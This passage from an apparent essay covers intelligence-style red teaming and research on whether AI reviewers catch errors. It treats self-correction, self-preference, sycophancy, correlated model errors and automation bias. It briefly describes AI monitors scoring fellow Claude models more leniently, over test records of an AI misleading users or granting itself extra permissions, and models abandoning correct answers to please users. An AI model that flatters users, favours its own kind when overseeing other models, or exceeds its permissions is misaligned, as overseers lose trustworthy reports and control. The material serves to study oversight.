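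Seven years later, President Barack Obama received the kind of disagreement that Congress had wanted. The CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there, but nobody had a clear picture of him. In *The Finish* (2012), the journalist Mark Bowden reports that the CIA's lead analyst put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. A separate team at the National Counterterrorism Center reviewed the evidence, and its lowest estimate was 40%. Morell told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than this one. Obama said the odds were a coin toss, and ordered the raid that killed bin Laden.

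The result doesn't prove that 95% was the best estimate, since an event with a 40% chance happens two times in five. The extra reviewers read the same evidence as the CIA and differed mainly in how much they trusted it.

The range was still useful because the president could consider whether he would order the raid even if the lowest figure was right. If he would, he didn't need to settle the argument. The decision on the clinic plan may depend on which figure is right. If the minister would close eleven clinics given a 95% chance that the plan was sound, but not given a 40% chance, she has a good reason to pay for a visit to the river before she decides.

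### Five procedures for challenging a judgement

In *devil's advocacy*, a person or team builds the strongest case against the prevailing judgement, whether or not they believe that case. They list the assumptions behind the judgement, pick the ones that look weakest, and search for evidence that those are false. The method suits questions where everybody already agrees on the answer.

*Team A/Team B* analysis is more useful when an organisation already has two serious views. Each team makes the best case for its own conclusion from the same evidence, and other analysts judge between them. This resembles a debate between AIs, but the human teams can also phone people in the district.

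A *key assumptions check* may not need an opponent. Analysts write down what they are taking for granted and ask why they believe it. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper that did this well. The paper listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, gave the evidence for and against each, worked out what would follow if each was wrong, and considered whether any had stopped being true. That last step might have helped Israel in 2023. The method's weakness is that it only tests the assumptions analysts list, and perhaps nobody at the ministry would think to write down that patients can cross the river.

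In *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), analysts draw a table with a column for every plausible explanation and a row for every piece of evidence. They rate how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They then add up only the negative ratings and prefer the explanation with the fewest points against it.

Mandel and colleagues show that the rule can give odd results. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for explanation A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for explanation B. Only negative ratings count, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B wins, although four of the five pieces strongly favour A. The rule may come from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence questions rarely concern universal claims like this, and one contrary report seldom refutes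 the claim that a particular country is building a bomb.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the *premortem* in 2007. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down the reasons before anyone speaks. This makes it easier to mention a weakness without seeming disloyal. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods such as listing its advantages and disadvantages, though this is an improvement only if they were overconfident.

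All five procedures can fail because of who controls them. A minister's office that wants the closures can ask a red team only how to carry them out smoothly, not whether to do so. A team that receives only the AI's summary cannot discover that the map is wrong, so it needs the map itself and the local road records. Team B had that kind of access to the secret files. And if nobody has to respond to the team's report, the minister's office can ignore it. The Israeli warnings of September 2023 went to a long list of decision-makers, but receiving them did not oblige anyone to respond.

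### What experiments have found

In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they received a recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique than when they received only a single expert's recommendation. The evidence was less clear for *dialectical inquiry*, in which people compare the plan with a counterplan that starts from opposite assumptions.

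Later work has not changed this much. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from the fifty years after 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Schwenk's comparison is encouraging for a minister with one AI adviser, because she too has a single recommendation and no critique. But most of the experiments used students, who had no superior to offend, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments left out leadership altogether.

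The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wanted to know whether a critic's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, about how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low figure and learned that two others agreed. A further person, B, either agreed too or argued for a high figure. Some participants believed that B meant it, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments, and B's were identical in both versions. Participants who thought B was playing a part mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

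In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, 2001) measured the number and quality of solutions that groups produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one who held the assigned view, and one who held the opposite view. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced better results than groups with any of the devil's advocates. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth suggests this is partly because people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

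Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, since a critic acting on orders can be better than no critic, and a sincere one better still. Nemeth's experiments did not include AI critics or measure whether people reached the right answer, but they suggest that a more eloquent AI might not solve the problem. B's arguments were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what participants believed about B, and an official who tells an AI to object knows that it is objecting on instruction.

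To test ACH more directly, Mandel and colleagues recruited 50 British intelligence analysts in 2018. The researchers trained a random half in the method and had them use it, while the other half worked however they liked. All 50 estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four invented tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve features were in each, so the researchers could calculate good answers with probability theory. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later studied the same analysts' written work.

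| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between rated and calculated usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The difference in average error could be due to chance, but there is no sign that ACH made the analysts more accurate. Random guesses would have had an average error of 0.33. ACH helped the analysts see which evidence was useful, but those who saw this best were no more accurate than the rest of their group. This may be partly because the method has no step for population shares, and most analysts who used it ignored those shares.

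Many of the analysts also departed from the instructions. Only 5 of the 25 drew their conclusion from inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, and only 11 reordered their table as taught. They averaged 14 months in the job and had received half a day's training. The results are therefore better evidence of how ACH performs as busy organisations teach it than of what an expert could do with it. In 2020 Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants a different task, with evidence of uncertain reliability, and again found that ACH did not make people's probability estimates more coherent.

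Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' accuracy more than the technique did. If someone assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four mutually exclusive possibilities, the total is 1.2, and subtracting 0.05 from each brings it to 1. Corrections of this kind cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61%. This result needs some caution because averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. But averaging also helped put the four tribes in the right order, which it could not do for random answers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the answers of just two or three people. A ministry could therefore get much of the benefit by combining separate estimates from three officials, perhaps collected after a debate.

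Experiments on other techniques and other groups of analysts have been inconclusive. Artner and colleagues mention a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one experiment and made little difference in another. They also cite research in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

The RAND researchers read 63 intelligence papers. Six of 29 CIA assessments openly used structured techniques, as did four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and eight of 20 in a mixed sample. Papers that used them generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. The researchers did not measure which kind was more accurate, and analysts who choose these methods may be more open-minded to begin with. A decade after the 2004 Act, no agency they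 consulted routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work.

### When red teams become ritual or political

A review that nobody evaluates can easily become a formality. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if analysts use them only to meet a requirement, and many analysts complain that the techniques take too long. A review done as a formality may be worse than none, because it lets the decision-maker say she has heard the other side.

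Red teams can also tell people what they want to hear. In 2002 a group working under Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaeda and told White House staff that the two had close ties, which the CIA doubted. The group's members believed they were challenging a complacent agency. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called their work inappropriate because they had presented it as intelligence without making clear that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

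Defenders of red teams accept that such things happen and blame the way organisations run the teams. Micah Zenko, who interviewed many red-teamers for his book *Red Team* (2015), argues that a red team won't work unless the boss wants it to. He also thinks members should know the organisation well without belonging to the part they are judging. They need access to the raw evidence and to people who will answer awkward questions about it, as well as some protection for their careers. An official who needs a plan's author to recommend them for promotion will probably choose mild criticisms of the plan.

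The third condition is that dissenters must get a reply. The Church's devil's advocate always got one, because a case could not proceed until someone had dealt with his objections. The American State Department set up a similar system, the Dissent Channel, in 1971. Diplomats who disagree with a policy can write to the department's leadership, which has to give them a substantive answer, normally within 60 working days. The channel's rules forbid reprisals. The leadership can still reject the dissent. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but American policy did not change.

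Even so, a duty to reply makes it harder to ignore an objection by accident, and leaves a record of who overruled it and why. If an official writes that the crossing may flood, the minister's office should have to say in writing what it has done to check. One reason to require a written reply is that "The AI has confirmed that the road is open" would look weak in one.

These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from case histories in which several things went wrong at once. Nobody has compared agencies that require a reply with otherwise similar agencies that do not. Meeting the conditions also takes a lot of skilled staff time. A ministry should probably take three of its best planners off other work for a month only when a decision is as hard to reverse as closing clinics.

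### Red teams that use AI

The organisations that built these procedures are now adopting AI. Hoodline's *CIA Taps AI Office Mates To Help Spies Sift Secrets Faster* (2026) quotes Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, as saying in April 2026 that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but will help draft key judgements and check drafts. Pulse's *From Spies to Systems* adds that AI assistants may help test conclusions, and that the CIA tried about 300 AI projects in 2025 and has produced its first intelligence report written autonomously by AI.

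Some officials have proposed using AI to encourage doubt. In a paper for the Aspen Institute (2024), Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, discussed OSIRIS, a CIA system that summarises huge amounts of publicly available information. She suggested that its chatbot could help users question assumptions and explore alternative scenarios. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, December 2025) describes a joint project by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel that studied how people and conversational AI can work together in war games. Both accounts explain what the tools are for, but neither gives measurements of whether AI-generated dissent makes assessments more accurate.

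A risk of the CIA's plan is that part of the review becomes self-review if an assistant both drafts a key judgement and checks it. The assistant may well notice that the draft gives no level of confidence or confuses an assumption with a finding. It is much less likely to notice that four reports share one source, unless it can see where each report came from.

A red team that uses the same AI as the planners can remain useful, but its members should list their own objections before consulting it. Suppose that five officials each have a 30% chance of thinking of flooding on their own, and the AI has a 10% chance of mentioning it. If the officials think independently, the chance that at least one of them raises flooding is about 83%. If they start by asking the AI for objections and discuss only those, the chance falls to 10%. If they write their own lists first and then consult the AI, the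 chance that flooding comes up is about 85%.

The figures are invented, and real officials in one ministry share many blind spots. But the AI can add to the officials' lists only if they have already written them, and an early list from the AI may anchor the whole discussion. This is also a good reason to begin with a premortem on paper.

A red team will often need summaries because nobody can read everything that a system like OSIRIS collects. If the planners and the red team both rely on summaries from the same AI, and it leaves out a district engineer's report on flooding, neither group will know the report exists. The red team should therefore be able to search the original documents and read some that the AI did not select.

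Unlike the officials, an AI critic can call the minister's favourite plan foolish without risking a promotion. But it has no standing, so her staff can delete its objection and reword the request until they get a milder one. A human red team could prevent this by keeping the AI's first answer and adopting any objection its members find convincing. The minister's office would then have to reply to named officials.

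Those officials would then have to understand the objection well enough to defend it. If the red team has the AI write its criticisms and the planners have it write their replies, the ministry will have a complete file of objections and replies that no official has thought about.

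## Whether an AI's errors show up when it, or another AI, checks them

A human red team takes skilled people away from other work, so decision-makers who want an AI's plan reviewed will more often ask an AI, either the same one or another. The views described so far differ on whether that review will approve bad plans less often than good ones. Researchers have tested this, mostly on questions with known answers, so they can count the errors each review misses.

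### Asking the same model to look again

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. After two reviews, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

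GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to most of the mathematics problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. In the common-sense test, many of the wrong options sounded plausible, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. But revising only wrong answers can't lower the score, and a ministry that needs its plans reviewed can't use this method because it doesn't know which plans are wrong.

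Huang and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 each mathematics question nine times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. This reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with a mistake the model makes nearly every time, such as trusting the ministry's faulty map.

### Errors shown as someone else's

Those models are long obsolete, and later work suggests that part of their trouble was a habit that training can change. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the sentence appeared as the start of the model's own reply. Models often corrected the user and let the identical mistake stand when it looked like their own. Tsui calls this the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

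1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. A model with the average blind spot that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't start to. Tsui traces this to training examples, which rarely show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through an answer. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, train on many examples that do show this, and they had little or no blind spot.

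The 64.5% comes from planted errors, so it doesn't show that the ministry could solve the problem by pasting the plan into a new conversation as somebody else's work. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For such errors, *b*, the rate at which the review approves wrong advice, would be about 0.9 or higher.

Planted errors also make poor training material. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to spot and fix artificial mistakes. The models hardly improved at correcting their own mistakes, even on simple tasks, and when they noticed one, they often repeated it. A ministry that wants to test its AI as a reviewer should therefore use bad plans the AI has produced, rather than good plans in which an official has inserted a wrong sum.

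More capable models may not be better at correcting their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper's proposed explanation is that strong models no longer make the shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. That is plausible, but a comparison of so few models can't establish it.

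### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

When an AI reviews a plan it has made, it usually still has the reasoning that produced the plan in its context. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) argues that this passes the original mistake on to the reviewer, and recommends giving the finished plan to a new copy of the same model without the reasoning.

Brilliant adds that repeating a review doesn't help when the reviewer shares the adviser's blind spots. Ten approvals are then no stronger evidence than one, though they may reassure the reader much more.

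The argument for fresh copies isn't yet backed by measurements, and one experiment points the other way. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents judge whether documents supported a claim. On one set of claims, agents that could see the earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't. Earlier reasoning may contain useful work as well as mistakes. It seems sensible for the ministry to give the reviewer all of the first AI's source documents but not its arguments, though the fresh copy will still read the same map.

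### How much the model's stated confidence is worth

The minister's office might not need the AI to correct its plan if the AI could identify the doubtful parts. This requires the AI to be well *calibrated*, which means, for example, that it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) cites evidence that a model forms an internal signal of confidence just after finishing an answer, and that this signal affects the confidence it reports. But the signal may be a poor guide to accuracy. Ji's agents were right in only about 58% of the cases where their stated confidence was 0.9 or more, and in 62.9% of those where it was between 0.6 and 0.7. Half the claims were true to the documents, so guessing would have scored 50%. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one would have had the higher confidence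 about 61% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, is more encouraging. Anthropic asked its models obscure factual questions and subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. A model that gets 70 out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the rest scores 40, while one that gets 60 right, 10 wrong and admits uncertainty about the other 30 scores 50. Mythos Preview had the highest scores of the Claude models, which Anthropic interprets as better calibration. Part of the improvement could come from greater knowledge, which also raises the score. The test also measures recall of obscure facts, which is quite different from judging whether eleven clinics should close.

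An AI may also explain convincingly why it went wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models' explanations of their errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the two do not always match. An official who receives a thoughtful apology from an AI for one wrong journey time should still check the next one it gives.

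### Whether a model favours its own work

A reviewer can be competent and still biased. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models prefer text they have written themselves, a tendency called *self-preference*. This would raise *b* whenever an adviser grades its own plan, and would be particularly awkward for AI developers who have their models review the behaviour of other models.

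In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models judge an AI's behavior differently when told that the AI is Claude. A weaker model produced records of itself carrying out tasks, and in some of them it did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. Other models then scored how safely it had behaved. Anthropic sometimes told them that Claude had produced the record and sometimes that another company's model had.

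Claude Haiku 4.5 scored work noticeably more leniently when it believed the work was Claude's, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude too. Sonnet 4.6 showed some favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. The bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and under 0.1 for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

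So developers can apparently reduce this bias a great deal. But the test measured only the effect of a label. None of the graders had written the records, so Anthropic did not find out whether a model grades text more leniently when it recognises the text as its own without a label.

Even a grader with no favouritism may pass a flawed plan because it would have made the same mistake. In another part of its assessment, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored other Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that a model may score well only because it reasons like its grader.

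### What "are you sure?" measures

The most common question people ask an AI about its advice is probably "are you sure?". Asking it shows that the person has doubts, so a sycophantic AI may back down whether or not its answer was right.

Brilliant summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained on human ratings tend to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. People's ratings favoured agreeable answers, so the training encouraged this. In one experiment, the researchers told models that a correct answer looked wrong and asked whether they were sure, and the models often abandoned it.

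Some invented figures show how little an official can learn by challenging an AI's recommendations. Suppose 80 out of 100 recommendations are right and that, when challenged, the AI withdraws 30% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It stands by 56 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones, so those it defends have an 82% chance of being right, compared with 80% before the challenge. Of the 32 it withdraws, 24 were right. An AI that never withdrew a recommendation would be no more informative, because it would defend the wrong ones as firmly as the right ones.

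Newer models appear to stick to their judgments more firmly, at least in Anthropic's tests. One test used invented theories and research. Anthropic asked each model directly whether a thing was real, and separately how people usually apply it, which assumes that it is. A model failed if it rejected the thing when asked directly but answered the other question as if it were real. Mythos Preview was the most consistent Claude model on this test. It tied for first with the older Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on another test, of whether models will state what they believe to be false under pressure. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, so newer releases aren't always firmer. Mythos Preview also gave in to persistent questioning in some conversations about its own values.

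These tests don't show whether an AI's verdict on a clinic plan depends on what the minister seems to want. Her staff could check by borrowing the two-sided design, telling the AI in one conversation that a colleague considers the plan sound and in another that a colleague considers it badly flawed. If the AI agrees with the colleague both times, they should ignore both verdicts.

### Whether another company's model makes different mistakes

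An official who has stopped relying on an AI to check its own advice might have another company's AI check it. This should help if the companies train their models on different data and in different ways, so that one model can detect errors the other misses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on a large scale. They collected the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

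Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for a ministry using one model to check another, because it will naturally choose the best two it can afford.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If one model turned down an applicant, there was a good chance the rest would too. Similarly, if a minister shows a plan to several AIs and one approves it, the others could be more likely to approve it too.

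Goel and colleagues examined what this does to reviews. They start from the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A simple measure of similarity counts only the agreement beyond that:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

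If the two models are both right or both wrong in 95% of cases, the result is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how strongly it favoured that answer.

They then had nine models judge many other models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. But the relationship remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model above a Llama model, 71% to 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher, 51% to 41%, when both answered the questions in multiple-choice form.

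Two papers from 2026 found shared errors in work closer to a government's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with what the paper gives as a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This may be the most relevant result for the health ministry, because its plan is largely a forecast of how many patients will reach the new clinic.

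Some evidence suggests that two models' errors can overlap much less. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, although several other models were nearly interchangeable. With so few tasks, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.36, still much lower than in the forecasting study. How much two models' errors overlap depends on the task, so the ministry would have to measure it on plans like its own.

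*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both went wrong in the same places. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that the human graders followed unwritten conventions, in which case any judge that read the instructions literally would appear to make the same mistakes.

### How many opinions a panel contains

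Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. If each opinion has error variance σ², the average of *n* independent opinions has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting this equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally precise:

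m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five equally reliable opinions with a correlation of *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to *m* = 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. Adding more opinions of the same kind hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Judges with the same individual abilities but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas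 independent judges who agreed unanimously would almost never have been wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same thing in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

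| Panel | Opinions | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three roles played by GPT-5.5 (Ji) | 3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and instructions (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
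| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much larger panel and found that its 32 models supplied about two effective votes.

The effective number describes the precision of an average and doesn't predict how well a vote will do. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. A ministry that consults several AIs should read the minority's reasons instead of just counting verdicts.

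An average correlation can also hide an error that all the reviewers share. In the earlier example, each reviewer approved 6 of every 20 wrong plans, and three independent approvals made a plan over 99% likely to be right, compared with 93% for one. Suppose that 4 of those 6 wrong plans contain an error that all three reviewers miss, like the one in the map. Unanimous approval then raises the chance only to about 94%, because the extra reviewers catch only mistakes that they don't all share. Out of every 100 plans, the ministry also loses about seven more good ones to single objections.

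### Personas that vote

The formula gives especially low counts of independent opinions for products that use a single model to play a whole panel. If one model plays all five personas in Moot, the voting app that Constantin describes, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the user gets about one and a half independent opinions, however lively the discussion.

In Jain's *Echo*, eight personas, including a psychologist, a venture capitalist and a devil's advocate, debate a decision for 30 seconds and deliver a consensus verdict. Jain states that Gemini 2.5 Flash plays all eight and that each debate costs less than a tenth of a cent. Nobody has published how correlated the personas' errors are. If they were as correlated as those of Ji's three GPT-5.5 agents, the eight personas would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent opinions.

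Ji's agents played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The advocate and the expert made nearly the same errors on most sets of claims, and whenever they agreed, they outvoted the sceptic. Ji then tried to improve the panel by rewriting its instructions in seven ways. On 49 of 120 new claims, the panel was wrong under the original instructions and under every rewrite. The best rewrite fixed seven errors, all cases where the panel had previously declined to give a verdict, because it made the panel more willing to give one, though it provided no new information.

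Personas are sometimes useful. Ji's sceptic made noticeably different errors from the advocate on two of the six sets of claims. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) asked personas which stories resembled each other, and found an error correlation of 0.39 among the more distinctly written personas and 0.46 among the rest. A vote combining personas with several model families reached 75.8%, compared with 67.7% for the best individual. Similarity between stories, unlike whether a road floods, is partly a matter of viewpoint, so one persona may see something that another doesn't.

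### What makes a second check more independent

Choosing another developer's model helps in some tests and hardly at all in others. In *SynthAVE*, it lowered the error correlation from 0.53 to 0.34. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the correlation among three Gemini models.

The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time and would raise many objections to good plans. By majority vote, the three strongest models scored 93.3% and a mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest replacing at most two members of a panel of five or seven strong models with models that make different errors. When they did this,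 the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by up to about one percentage point. Choosing the replacements required a set of questions with known answers, which a ministry would have to build from its own past decisions.

Checking the advice in a fresh conversation is worth doing despite the thin evidence for it, because it takes little effort and keeps the first AI's arguments out of the checker's view. It also makes the verdict depend less on what the minister said earlier. But it doesn't change what the model learned in training or correct faults in the documents.

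Giving the reviewer different evidence deals with those faults directly. Ji points out that when agents all read the same documents, discussion cannot reveal a source that none of them has. Even a second copy of the ministry's own AI could find the problem with the crossing if it had the road department's flood records, while five rival models with the original map would probably miss it. I expect new documents to matter more than a new model when a plan depends on local facts, although none of these experiments compares the two.

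Asking again, asking for harsher criticism, assigning a persona or adding another round of discussion mostly changes the wording. Such requests can still bring out an objection the model could have made but didn't, as "Wait" did in Tsui's experiment. An official can then look into the objection, but if none appears, she has learned very little.

The most reliable improvement is to use a tool that runs or measures something. A program can add up the staffing costs or confirm that a quoted regulation exists, and its result doesn't depend on whether the AI finds the plan persuasive. But the program needs data from outside the plan. If it recalculates every journey time from the original map, it will confirm them all even if the map is wrong.

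## Whether people catch bad advice while the adviser is helping them

A ministry that checks its AI's plan with other models and tools will usually still have an official read the plan before anyone acts on it. Many organisations rely on this practice, called keeping a *human in the loop*, to stop errors the machines miss. It works only if the official approves bad advice less often than good advice, so the approval formula applies to her too. Her *a* is the share of right recommendations she accepts, and her *b* is the share of wrong recommendations she accepts. Psychologists have measured both since the 1990s, at first with cockpit instruments.

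### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, someone misses a problem because an automated aid did not report it. In an *error of commission*, someone follows the aid even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. An official who never thinks of floods because the AI's plan leaves them out makes an error of omission. If she signs the plan with the road department's flood records on her desk, she makes an error of commission.

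Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some had an aid that told them when a gauge needed attention, and the rest had no aid. On six occasions the aid failed to report an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that contradicted the gauges and the students' training, and they followed it about 65% of the time.

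Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. When an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered additional signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. An official who sincerely says she checked a plan may therefore misremember what she looked at.

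Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute these errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do pays less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling well. The rare mistakes of a more reliable aid can therefore be harder to catch. They found the problem in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that telling people to be careful does not prevent it. Some people even look straight at the reading that contradicts the aid and fail to take it in. If the ministry made officials tick a box to confirm that they had opened the flood records, it still wouldn't know whether they had taken in what the records said.

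### Radiologists and aircraft spotters

Experience helps more in some professions than in others. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and sort them into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI, but the researchers had chosen these categories themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

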